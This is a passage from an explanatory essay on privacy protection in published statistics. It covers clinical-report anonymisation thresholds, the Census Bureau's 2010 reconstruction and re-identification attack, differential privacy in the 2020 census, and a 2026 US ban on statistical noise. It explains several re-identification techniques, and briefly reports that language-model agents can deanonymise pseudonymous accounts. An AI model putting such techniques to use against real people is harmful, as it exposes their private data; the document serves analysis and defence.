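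Even a low risk limit covers only identity disclosure, so an attacker can still learn a diagnosis that everyone in a group shares. Some statistical methods require variety within each group, but EMA suggests they may be unsuitable because they limit the inferences researchers can draw.

### An attack on a clinical report

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes the first practical test of the EMA and Health Canada approach on a clinical study report. The report covered a trial of eye drops for people with diabetes who were having cataract surgery, and the test targeted the trial's 500 US patients. A team from the company Privacy Analytics anonymised the report by removing or coarsening details until the estimated risk, including a margin for error, was no more than 0.09. A separate team from the firm Good Research then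 tried to identify patients using public records, social media and other sources.

The attackers found six suspected matches, or 1.2% of the patients. They rated their confidence at under 20% for four of the matches and under 40% for the other two. The attack took 145 hours, or about 24 hours per suspected match. Nobody confirmed any of the matches, because the manufacturer held only coded data and would have had to go back to the trial sites. Branson and colleagues calculated that about 23% of suspected matches were correct in earlier tests where matches were checked. At that rate, one or two of these six would be correct.

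Four of the six came from death records, although only five patients in the trial had died. The attackers therefore had a candidate, though a weak one, for nearly every patient who died, but for only two of the others. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) had also found that deaths were the only records in a Canadian database of drug side effects for which re-identification was demonstrably plausible. An overall success rate, like an average, can hide a higher risk to one group.

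The test is good evidence that a stranger spending a few weeks on this report would have learned little from it. It is weaker evidence for 0.09, which applies to an attacker who already knows the target's characteristics. In the ONS test, nearly all the claims were about people the intruders knew, and Good Research's team included no friends or relatives of the patients. Branson and colleagues also note that they tested only one trial, that its patients did not have a rare disease, that real criminals might use stolen data, and that less expert anonymisers might do worse. Branson and colleagues came from Novartis, whose group included the trial's sponsor, and from the firms that anonymised and attacked the report, though the anonymising and attacking teams worked independently.

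### The dispute over thresholds

Khaled El Emam, a co-author of both papers, developed many of the methods behind this approach and is one of its main defenders. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten criticized the general idea in *No Silver Bullet* (2014). They argued that calculations of re-identification risk are unscientific because they depend on artificially narrow assumptions about what an attacker knows and will try.

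The company's calculation was correct for an attacker who knows only what the company assumed, but an attacker who knows more can face much better odds. Suppose 22 patients share the same age band, sex and country, which gives each a re-identification risk of 0.045. If an attacker also knows the month of a patient's operation, and only two of the 22 had surgery that month, that patient's risk is 0.5.

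Defenders can reply that any decision to publish involves assumptions about attackers, and that a calculation at least makes them visible. In practice, the alternative was often worse. Branson and colleagues report that by 2018 companies had used a verbal scale such as "low" or "high" risk for 61% of the dossiers published under Policy 0070, and a calculation for only 10%. Each company that used a verbal scale had devised its own method. EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* reports that for 28 of 29 early products, companies had relied solely on blacking out text, which tends to remove more useful information than coarsening does. EMA now prefers calculations and requires companies to justify using a verbal scale.

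The defenders also point to the poor results of actual attacks. In one test that Branson and colleagues cite, researchers compared 15,000 de-identified hospital records with a marketing database. They suspected 20 matches, of which two were correct. Narayanan and Felten's objection still applies, since a failed attack shows only what those attackers could do with the data they had.

In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye found that 15 demographic characteristics would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, even a heavily sampled one. They built a statistical model to estimate how likely it is that someone who looks unique in a sample shares the same characteristics with someone outside it. Their finding challenges data holders' common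 argument that sampling protects people because such a match may exist.

A file with those 15 characteristics would fail the 0.09 limit if the company counted them all, since nearly everyone would be in a group of one. The finding is a stronger argument against publishing detailed records than against the limit. But the company decides which characteristics to count. Under EMA's guidance, a characteristic is an identifier only if it is stable over time, differs enough between people, and is something an attacker could know. A company that wrongly decides that an attacker could not know ten of the 15 can report a misleadingly low risk. Much of the dispute is about what an attacker could know, which no choice of limit can settle.

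A numerical risk limit also gives companies no reason to stop removing detail once they have met it. Ferran and Nevitt (2019), in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, noted that the guidance graded anonymisation by risk but not by usefulness. EMA now partly addresses this with a form that requires companies to name up to five especially useful variables and explain how they preserved them.

### When attackers improve

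Participants in the eye-drop trial were protected partly because finding even a doubtful match took 24 hours. Language models make this kind of work much faster. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) reports that AI agents could identify the people behind some pseudonymous accounts and interview transcripts, a task that would take a human investigator hours. In the paper's best result on matching accounts across two websites, a system based on language models found 68% of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches it claimed were correct, while the best older method found almost none.

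Their targets had written freely about themselves, so the figures don't apply to clinical reports that a company has carefully anonymised. But those reports also contain prose about individual patients. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification, including that of gathering scattered public information.

Easier attacks can raise both parts of the formula, the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. If the chance of an attempt by the vetted researchers rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the risk for a patient in a group of five would rise from 0.06 to 0.10, and the file would no longer pass. The chance of success rises when an attacker can find out more about each target, because the groups of patients who look alike become smaller.

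The figure of one in 11 also assumes a single guess. El Emam and colleagues distinguished a mildly motivated attacker, who checks only one possible match, from a highly motivated one, who tries to check them all. With 11 candidates and a reliable way to check them, the probability of success is 1/11 for one check, 4/11 (0.36) for four, and 1 for all 11. An AI agent could make more checks with almost no extra effort where the evidence is online. It would still need evidence linking a name to the trial, which may not exist for many patients.

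A report that met the limit in 2017 may therefore exceed it now, even though neither has changed. The EDPB's draft treats data as personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. It recommends periodic reassessment, but reassessment cannot protect copies people have already downloaded.

The EDPB also recommends a safety margin from the start. A company that expects better attacks to halve its groups during a report's useful life would need groups of 22 today to have 11 left later. That may be feasible in a large trial of a common condition. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers* (2025) confirms that since May 2025 the policy has covered all new medicines except generics and similar copies. Some of these medicines treat diseases so rare that a whole trial may not contain 22 similar patients.

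## The 2020 US census and the adoption of differential privacy

The US Census Bureau protected its 2010 census much as ONS did in 2011, by swapping some households between places and keeping the details secret. By 2017 it was testing this protection by attacking its own published tables, and because of the results it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Statisticians have argued ever since about whether the attack showed a real danger and whether the new method justified the loss of accuracy.

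### Rebuilding records from tables

The Bureau treated individual records from the 2010 census as much riskier than tables. It published only a 10% sample of the records and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it assumed that combining people into counts would hide them, and it published more than 150 billion counts, many for single census blocks, which can have just one resident.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, show that publishing tables instead of individual records often did not hide people's characteristics. For a block in South Dakota with one resident, one table gives the resident's race, another sex and age group, and another ethnicity. Together they describe a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29, although no single table contains that description.

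In larger blocks, each published count is an equation that the unknown records must satisfy, and software can search for a set of records that satisfies every equation. For one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set does, and it includes one man aged 67 to 69. Anyone who knows a man of that age on the block can learn what race he gave on his census form, unless the Bureau had swapped his record.

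The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild a record for each of the 308.7 million people in the census, giving their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They then calculated how much any other set of records that fit the tables could differ from theirs. With ages grouped into 38 bands, no other set was possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An outsider could do the same calculation from public data and would know that the rebuilt records for those blocks were exactly the ones behind the tables.

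The tables came from the swapped data, so some of the rebuilt records were in the wrong place. When the researchers compared the rebuilt records with the original census responses, 92% matched a real person in the same block on all five characteristics using the age bands, and 47% did using exact ages.

Rebuilt records have no names, so the researchers tested whether an attacker could add them by comparing the records with two lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. One list came from marketing companies around 2010. The other came from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with nearly perfect information. The researchers counted a match as confirmed if the race and ethnicity on the rebuilt record agreed with the named person's census response.

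| | Commercial list | Nearly perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Matched to a rebuilt record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Confirmed | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Share of matches confirmed | 41% | 78% |

### Would guessing have worked as well?

These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how well an attacker could do by guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau had never compared its results with guessing. They were responding to an earlier version of the results, in which 46.5% of rebuilt records matched a real person on exact age and the other characteristics.

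One simulation filled 10,000 blocks with people of random ages and sexes, then drew new combinations at random. Of these new combinations, 52.6% matched someone in the block. Assigning everyone in a block its most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8% of the time, because Americans of the same race tend to live near each other. Together, the two methods would be expected to match about 41% of people (0.526 × 0.778 ≈ 0.409) without using any table of ages, only slightly fewer than the Bureau's reconstruction matched.

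Francis (2022) argued in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* that guessing a block's majority race is the kind of inference census data is supposed to allow. Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so the Bureau could not treat one of them as the truth.

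Calculating how much solutions can differ largely resolves Muralidhar's objection. There is only one solution for 97 million people, and nationwide no other solution could differ in more than about 20% of records.

The Bureau's researchers conceded that, with the commercial list, someone who assigned each block's most common race and ethnicity to everyone would be right in 46% of matches, compared with 41% for the reconstruction. But they argued that overall averages were the wrong test. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, whether or not she returned her census form. Abowd and colleagues count learning something about a person as a breach only if the attacker could not have learned it without that person's own record.

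They therefore looked at 3.4 million people for whom guessing usually fails. Each lived in a block with only one solution, was the only person of their sex and age band there, and had a race or ethnicity other than the block's most common one. With the nearly perfect list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them, and about 95% of those matches were correct. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity was right for 2.5%, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right for 20%.

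The paper's abstract overstates the result by applying the 95% to all 3.4 million people. The attack exposed 2.3 million of them, or 68%, and swapping had protected most of the others. But when the attacker did find a match, it was very likely to be correct. ONS's intruders, who worked by hand and on larger areas, were right less than half the time.

This is a good answer to Ruggles and Van Riper for people who differ from their neighbours, but it doesn't show much danger to anyone else. Critics also question how much harm the attack could do, since a person's race, age and sex are often available from voter registers or visible to the neighbours. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, finds no documented case of an outsider exposing an identified person's answers from census data. Abowd and colleagues reply that similar attacks could reveal that a couple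 is of the same sex, that a child is adopted, or that a household has more people than its lease allows, though they did not test any of these.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy states the argument about Lincoln County mathematically. It compares what an agency might publish from the real data with what it might publish if one person's record were different. If the two are nearly the same, readers can learn about the county but not much about any one resident.

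Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the formal definition. Let M be a procedure that uses random numbers to turn confidential data into published results. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible results,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E)

Here e is about 2.718. The same limit applies if the two datasets are swapped, so changing one record can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^ε. If ε is 0, the results reveal nothing about anyone and are useless. A larger ε allows more accuracy but gives less protection. The definition applies to any such procedure, including training an AI model.

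Suppose an office wants to publish how many of the four teachers in Anna's village have a long-term illness. An attacker already knows that the other three do not, so the true count is 1 if Anna is ill and 0 if she isn't. The attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that she is ill. The office adds a random whole number to the count, and each step away from zero is e times less likely than the one before. For ε = 1, the probabilities are:

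| Noise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46.2% |
| +1 | 17.0% |
| +2 | 6.3% |
| +3 | 2.3% |

Negative numbers have the same probabilities as positive ones, and larger numbers become rarer still.

The office publishes a 1. If Anna is ill, the noise was 0, which had a probability of 46.2%. If she isn't, the noise was +1, which had a probability of 17.0%. The attacker's belief that she is ill therefore rises from 50% to 0.462 ÷ (0.462 + 0.170) ≈ 73%. It would have risen by the same amount if the office had published a 3, because noise of +2 is also e times as likely as +3. If the office had published 0 or a negative number, the belief would have fallen to 27%.

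At ε = 1, an attacker who is 50% confident in a guess about someone's record before the release can be at most 73% confident after it, and one who starts at 1% can reach only 2.7%. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows, which is their main advantage over the health-data calculations. Those calculations become invalid when an attacker knows more than the company assumed.

The published count is wrong by 0.85 people on average, which would not matter for a city but makes a village's count of ill teachers almost meaningless. The agency can publish its method and its ε without weakening the guarantee, as long as it keeps the original data and the random numbers secret, whereas ONS could not be as open about swapping.

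### How losses add up

If the office publishes a second count of the same teachers with fresh noise at ε = 1, the attacker can combine the two. The losses add up to ε = 2. For an attacker who starts at 50%, the highest possible belief is e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε):

| Total ε | Highest belief after starting at 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

An agency's privacy-loss budget is the total privacy loss it allows across everything it publishes from a dataset. *Census TopDown* (2022) compares it to a fiscal budget that the agency divides among questions and levels of geography until none is left. ONS has no such total for its online table builder.

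For the final 2020 system, the Bureau kept its accounts in a related unit, ρ (rho), because it had switched to a kind of noise that gave more accurate results and that ρ describes better. Values of ρ also add up. To convert a total into ε, the Bureau also had to choose δ (delta), a small probability that the ε limit does not hold. It used one in ten billion. A standard conversion is:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

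The final privacy-loss budget for the redistricting tables, which states use to draw electoral districts, was ρ = 2.63. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this converts to ε = 2.63 + 2√(2.63 × 23.03) ≈ 18.2.

The Bureau's newsletter *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* gave a slightly different budget of ε = 19.61, the sum of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. The Bureau converted the two parts from ρ to ε separately and then added them, to make the total comparable with its earlier announcements. Adding the ρ values before converting gives a more accurate total.

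### Choosing a budget

The definition does not specify what ε an agency should use. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, treated this as an economic question. People can't each buy their own preferred mix of accuracy and privacy, because everyone uses the same statistics and one release affects everyone in the data, so somebody has to choose for all of them. They proposed setting ε where the loss to society from slightly less privacy equals the benefit of the extra accuracy.

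In the teacher count example, suppose each reduction of 0.1 in the average error is worth $1,000 to the people who use the figure, and each increase of 1 in ε costs the residents $3,000 in lost privacy. Raising ε from 1 to 2 reduces the average error from 0.85 to 0.28, which is worth about $5,750, so the office should do it. Raising ε from 2 to 3 reduces the error only to 0.10, which is worth about $1,760, so an office considering only whole numbers should stop at 2.

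Accuracy and privacy are hard to value in dollars because nobody buys or sells census accuracy, and few people could say what a unit of ε is worth to them. Adding up harm across a population can also hide who suffers it. The 3.4 million people in the Bureau's most exposed group were about 1% of the population, so the total benefit of accuracy could outweigh the total harm even if that group suffered most of it.

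John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist, but the Bureau chose its 2020 privacy-loss budget in a different way. Its Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, which the Bureau's *Modernizing Privacy Protections for the 2020 Census* (2021) describes as a group of senior career executives, made the decision. According to a paper on the new system by Abowd and colleagues, the committee generally set a minimum level of accuracy and asked for the smallest privacy loss that would achieve it.

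The drug regulators first set a limit on risk, then ask companies to keep as much useful detail as they can within it. The Bureau's approach starts with an accuracy requirement, which guarantees useful data but can allow whatever level of risk that accuracy entails.

The main requirement concerned redistricting. In at least 95% of areas, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to stay within five percentage points of its share in the comparison data. The Bureau developed its accuracy criteria in discussions with people who draw districts and with the Justice Department's civil rights division. It used 2010 data to find settings that met the target, because adjusting them on the 2020 data would have leaked information.

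It also released test versions of the 2010 census with the new protection and asked users what had gone wrong. The budget changed considerably along the way:

| Version | ε for people | ε for housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 tests | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| September and November 2020 tests | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Main April 2021 test | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

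The final figures cover only the redistricting tables. In 2023, the Bureau published more detailed tables from the same census, which increased the total privacy loss.

### How the system spent the budget

The Bureau named its main procedure TopDown because it starts with the whole country and works down through states, counties and smaller areas to blocks. At each level it adds noise to many counts. It then adjusts the results so that no count is negative and the counts for smaller areas add up to those for larger ones.

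In the April 2021 test, 51% of the privacy-loss budget for data on people went to blocks, 17% to groups of blocks and 15% to states. The other 17% or so went to the country as a whole, counties and tracts (which typically have about 4,000 residents). When the Bureau raised the budget in June, it allocated most of the increase to total population and to race and ethnicity in block groups and larger areas.

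The Bureau published each state's total population, which determines its number of seats in the House of Representatives, without added noise. It also handled American Indian and Alaska Native areas as separate branches, because they often cross county or state lines and would otherwise have accumulated more noise.

### Is an ε of 19.61 any protection?

At ε = 19.61, the definition allows one person's record to make a published result up to about 330 million times more likely. An attacker who was 50% sure of a fact about someone could in principle become almost certain of it. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, calculated that raising ε from 12.2 to 19.61 weakened the guarantee more than a thousandfold (e^19.61 ÷ e^12.2 ≈ 1,650). *Census TopDown* describes the system's overall privacy guarantees as "poorly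 understood". One complication is that the privacy budget does not cover the state totals, which are published exactly.

The Bureau's defenders can reply that ε describes the worst case, in which an attacker knows everyone else's answers and makes perfect use of every published number. Real attackers know less, and the budget is spread over a very large number of counts. Abowd and colleagues tested this by applying several kinds of protection to the 2010 data and repeating their attack. For the 3.4 million most exposed people, with the nearly perfect list, they found:

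| Protection | People matched | Share of matches correct |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 2.4 million | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.2 million | 97% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.0 million | 78% |
| The 2020 system | 0.7 million | 22% |

The 2020 system reduced the number of correct matches from 2.3 million to about 147,000. The attacker's matches were right about as often as guesses made in proportion to the block's population. The test used the settings for the more detailed tables released in 2023, so it covered more than the redistricting data. Swapping half of all homes protected people much less than the 2020 system and was far less accurate on most measures. Suppression was no better, because rules like those of the 1980 census would have withheld up to 88% of the block-level redistricting tables.

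This is strong evidence that the 2020 system stops the attack that worried the Bureau. But differential privacy was appealing because it would also protect people from attacks nobody had thought of, and a guarantee with an ε near 20 provides little such protection by itself. In practice the Bureau relied partly on trying an attack and seeing it fail, as ONS did with its intruders. The noise still has advantages over swapping, since outsiders can examine the method and the Bureau can calculate how much each further release adds to the total privacy loss.

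Kenny and colleagues raised a different doubt by predicting the race of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and the racial make-up of their census blocks. Their error rate was 15.1% with both the published 2010 data and the test data at ε = 12.2. They thought this result should count when weighing the drawbacks of the noise against its benefits. By the Bureau's definition, such predictions aren't a failure of privacy because they work whether or not a particular voter is in the census, though this may not reassure a voter who wants to keep her race private.

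### The effect on electoral districts

US courts require electoral districts to have nearly equal populations, and for US House districts they expect states to justify even very small differences. Districts drawn to be equal using noisy data will usually be slightly unequal in reality.

Kenny and colleagues used the April 2021 test data to measure the problem. At ε = 12.2, the population of an average voting precinct was off by 18 people, or about 1%. They generated 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts in which no district's population differed from the average by more than 0.1% in the test data. By the population counts published in 2010, which swapping had left exact, 9,915 of the maps broke that limit.

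The errors also tended to make counts too low in racially mixed precincts and too high in more uniform ones. The researchers thought one reason might be the Bureau's focus on accuracy for the largest group in each area.

The effects of the added noise could be larger in small elections. Researchers generated 10,000 maps of voting districts for a New York school district, then used voters' names and census data to estimate how many districts in each map would have a Black or Hispanic majority. With the 2010 data, 6,774 of the maps had two such districts, but 58% of those maps appeared to have one or none when the noisy data was used.

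The Bureau responded to this and other feedback by raising the budget to 19.61 and changing the adjustments it made after adding noise. Kenny and colleagues repeated their analysis and found a large improvement. Among the existing congressional districts they checked, the largest error fell from 2,164 people to 319. The undercount of mixed precincts fell by only about half, because the Bureau had concentrated on making other kinds of area accurate.

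In 2021 Alabama asked a federal court to block the Census Bureau from using differential privacy for the redistricting data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) explains the underlying concern that two districts with equal published populations would very likely have different confidential populations, which could affect electoral power if the differences were large or biased. The Bureau argued in a newsletter, *Preliminary Research into Alternatives and Supplements to Differential Privacy*, that reusing the 2010 methods was "not an option" and that returning to traditional methods would take at least six months.

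The lawsuit also made the reconstruction experiment easier to criticise, because Abowd's testimony described it more fully than the slides and tweets that had been outsiders' only sources. Ruggles and Van Riper used this description for their analysis. The judges refused Alabama's request in June 2021, and the Bureau published the data in August. The political argument continued, and in 2026 the US government banned statistical noise.

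### Later measurements

The early studies mostly compared the new data with published 2010 data, which already contained errors from swapping. In 2023 the Bureau released the unadjusted noisy counts from a trial run on the 2010 census. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, used these counts to estimate the errors from both methods. Because the size of the noise was public, they could subtract its effect and compare each method with the confidential data on average, without seeing that data.

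Researchers found that the differential privacy system's errors in racial and ethnic counts were about as large as those from swapping, and that both were usually small in absolute terms. This weakens the claim that differential privacy ruined previously accurate data. The Census Bureau had never published a measure of swapping's errors, so users had been working with similar errors since 1990 without being able to see them.

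Total population is different, because swapping kept it exact for every block. The new system gets the population of a block wrong by 4.9 people on average. For comparison, the Bureau estimates an average error of 5.5 people from missing some residents and counting others by mistake, and 1.5 from other problems such as putting a home in the wrong place. Kenny and colleagues calculated that the new noise increases the variance of block counts, a measure based on squared errors, by about 75%:

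(1.5² + 5.5² + 4.9²) ÷ (1.5² + 5.5²) ≈ 56.5 ÷ 32.5 ≈ 1.74

The adjustments made after adding noise were very important, because before them the average error for a block was 39.1 people. They also introduce some bias. Small blocks tend to gain two or three people, and large ones tend to lose some. When the researchers compared two separate runs of the system, the errors in the populations of towns and similar places had a correlation of 0.57, so a town with an error in one run was likely to have a similar one in the other. This would not happen if the errors were purely random.

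The noise is about the same size in large and small areas, so it matters most in small ones. Half of all inhabited blocks have 23 residents or fewer, and a typical error of three people in a racial group can be larger than the group itself. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* makes the same point about health statistics, which often divide a small number of cases by a small population. If a neighbourhood has two cases of a disease among 20 older residents, the rate is 10%. If the published population is 15, the same two cases give a rate of 13%.

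## The 2026 US ban on statistical noise

On 4 June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, issued an order, DAO 216-26, that banned the Census Bureau from protecting new statistical products with noise, meaning random changes to the figures. A committee of the Bureau's career executives had decided how much noise to use in the 2020 census, whereas the ban came from the political head of the Bureau's parent department. The order also applies to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the national accounts.

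### What the order requires

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) ranks three categories of disclosure control. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and using ranges, for every product. They may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of a product. They may never use noise infusion, which adds random values to certain entries in a dataset. UK guidance also recommends trying coarsening first, but it allows agencies to use random methods if they need them.

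The order makes accurate and objective information the department's primary goal. It sets no limit on disclosure risk. Its last policy clause rules out any reading that conflicts with the Constitution, a statute or a regulation, so the laws that require the Bureau to keep people's answers confidential still apply. The Bureau has to withhold a table if it cannot make it safe by coarsening or suppression.

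The order also gives lawyers a larger role. Before publishing any product, the directors of the two agencies must work with the department's general counsel to evaluate which laws apply to it. According to the order, these laws require different levels of protection, so the lawyers may be able to approve more detail in some products than in others.

### How the Bureau reads it

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, classifies record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble real ones) as noise infusion. The order's definition does not obviously cover swapping, which moves real records between places without adding random values. The Bureau's reading rules out a return to the methods of 2010, which many opponents of differential privacy had preferred.

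Neither document mentions random rounding, which can turn a village's count of 1 into a 0 or a 3. The order favours rounding, but this kind involves chance, so it is probably banned under the Bureau's description of noise as "random changes to data values".

The ban has several exemptions. It doesn't affect products that the Bureau has already published, including the 2020 census. The Bureau can keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more, so some old noise will remain in new statistics. It will also keep adding noise to some employment statistics until it renegotiates agreements with the states that supply the data and require the noise.

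Research is exempt too. A Bureau economist can publish a noisy table in a journal article, with a disclaimer that the views are her own, but the Bureau cannot release the same table as an official statistic. Brookings' *What's the noise?* adds that certain synthetic datasets for researchers remain exempt.

### The case for exact counts

An agency that adds noise publishes numbers it knows may be wrong. The Census Bureau says the order responds to concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Rounded numbers are usually wrong as well, but readers know the largest possible error. If an agency rounds to the nearest five, a published 10 means the true count is between 8 and 12. With noise, readers can only tell which counts are more or less likely. Brookings reports that supporters of the order find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand.

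The 2020 census also provides some evidence on accuracy. If the Census Bureau had rounded every block's population to the nearest five, the average error would have been about 1.2 people instead of 4.9.

It is harder to tell whether the order will improve public confidence, since the Bureau does not estimate how much trust it lost because of the noise. The order also leaves a lot of randomness in official statistics, because its definition covers only noise that protects confidentiality. The Bureau will continue to survey random samples and to use imputation, in which statisticians fill in missing answers by informed guesswork. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted points out that both practices make statistics noisy.

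### What rounding loses

Suppose a county wants to know how many older people need care at home in each of five villages. The last column of this table shows one typical result of adding noise at ε = 1.

| Village | True count | Nearest five | Range | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0–4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0–4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5–9 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0–4 | 2 |
| E | 12 | 10 | 10–14 | 14 |
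| Sum of the column | 23 | 15 | 15–35 | 25 |

The rounded counts are off by 1.6 people on average and the noisy counts by 0.8. Rounding also makes it look as if nobody in three villages needs care. A planner who adds up the rounded counts misses eight of the 23 people, and a planner who has only the ranges cannot tell whether the total is 15 or 35.

Rounding errors in small counts tend to go in the same direction, so they accumulate. If fifty villages each have two people who need care, the rounded counts add up to 0. The noisy counts would typically add up to 100, give or take ten. The county could publish a separate total for all fifty villages, but it could not anticipate every group of villages someone might want to total, such as those along a bus route.

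ONS found a similar difference with real data when it compared its 10-5 rule with the cell key method. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) also says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) that newer methods are often more accurate than rounding.

Noise can be less accurate than rounding, as the 2020 block populations show. The Census Bureau needed a lot of noise because it was protecting a very large number of overlapping counts at once. Rounding these counts to the nearest five would have kept them closer to their true values, but would have left many of them exposed to attacks that subtract one count from another.

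### Subtracting rounded tables

Suppose Anna, the teacher from the village in the earlier example, is 55, and her neighbours know she is the only woman of that age there. The census office publishes two tables on long-term illness and rounds both to the nearest five.

| Women with a long-term illness | True count | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 15 |
| Aged 56 and over | 12 | 10 |

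Anna is the only person who could be in the first count but not the second. If she were healthy, the two true counts would be equal and round to the same number. The published counts differ, so she must be ill. The neighbours can also work out the exact counts, because 13 and 12 are the only consecutive numbers that round to 15 and 10.

They were lucky, since only one in five pairs of consecutive numbers straddles a rounding boundary. But other overlapping tables would give them more chances. If the office published ten such pairs of tables and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one pair would expose Anna would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

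With noise at ε = 1 on each count, the neighbours would still be in considerable doubt about Anna after comparing one pair of tables. Ten pairs could remove almost all of that doubt, but the office could calculate this in advance and add more noise. Without noise, it would have to search its tables for dangerous overlaps and remove them, for example by publishing only one of the two age groups.

Ted argues that attacks on statistics amount to solving systems of equations, which becomes "trivial" when the numbers are exact. That is too strong for heavily rounded tables, where each count gives the attacker only a range and many different sets of records may fit. He accepts that coarsening and suppression can work when an agency publishes only a few statistics that are already coarse. A census is the opposite case, because its users want many detailed tables about small places.

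The Bureau could already coarsen and suppress its data when it planned the 2020 census, but it chose noise. The ban removes some of the Bureau's options and adds none, so the Bureau still has to trade accuracy and detail against confidentiality. The public could benefit if the Bureau had been choosing badly, perhaps by caring too little about exact counts. Otherwise, people will get less detail, weaker protection or both.

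### Consequences up to December 2026

The American Community Survey, a large annual survey, was the first major product that the ban delayed. For most of its more than 40 topics, including language and veteran status, it is the only source of local statistics. The Bureau usually publishes the one-year results in early September, but on 4 August it postponed the 2025 results without giving a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, protested to Lutnick that communities and businesses needed the figures to plan services and spend money well.

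The results appeared on 29 October, according to the Census Bureau's *Updates* (2026). *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, compared a sample of the new tables with those from the previous four years, choosing tables with smaller counts. It found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had systematically removed detail.

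This counts against predictions of immediate damage, but it is a fairly easy test, because the main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people and the Bureau can still draw on files that already contain noise. The five-year results will be more informative because they normally cover block groups, the next size up from census blocks. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards publishing them in January 2027. The previous edition came out on 29 January 2026, so this is not necessarily a delay.

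The Bureau expects the effects on other products to vary:

| Product | Planned change |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey | Gradual move to permitted methods, complete by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| Most other economic indicators | No change, since they already rely on suppression |
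| 2030 census | Demonstration data in mid-2027 for public comment |

The demonstration data will probably be outsiders' best chance to influence the 2030 census. Test releases before the 2020 census led the Bureau to change its settings considerably. This time users can ask for wider age groups or fewer tables, but not for a different amount of noise.

At a statisticians' conference in August, the Bureau's leaders conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*). In its own explanation, the Bureau warns that small areas and small population groups are the most likely to lose detail. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the reductions might include data for redistricting. Some people had opposed noise because they wanted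 better data for drawing districts, so the ban could work against their aim.

Some critics of the 2020 method also oppose the order. APDU reports that these critics have "deep concerns" about losing access to information on their communities. IPUMS, the data archive that Steven Ruggles founded, signed The Census Project's letter, although the letter concerns the survey delay and does not ask Lutnick to withdraw the order. A person can consistently think that the Bureau exaggerated the danger in 2020 and that it should be free to use noise.

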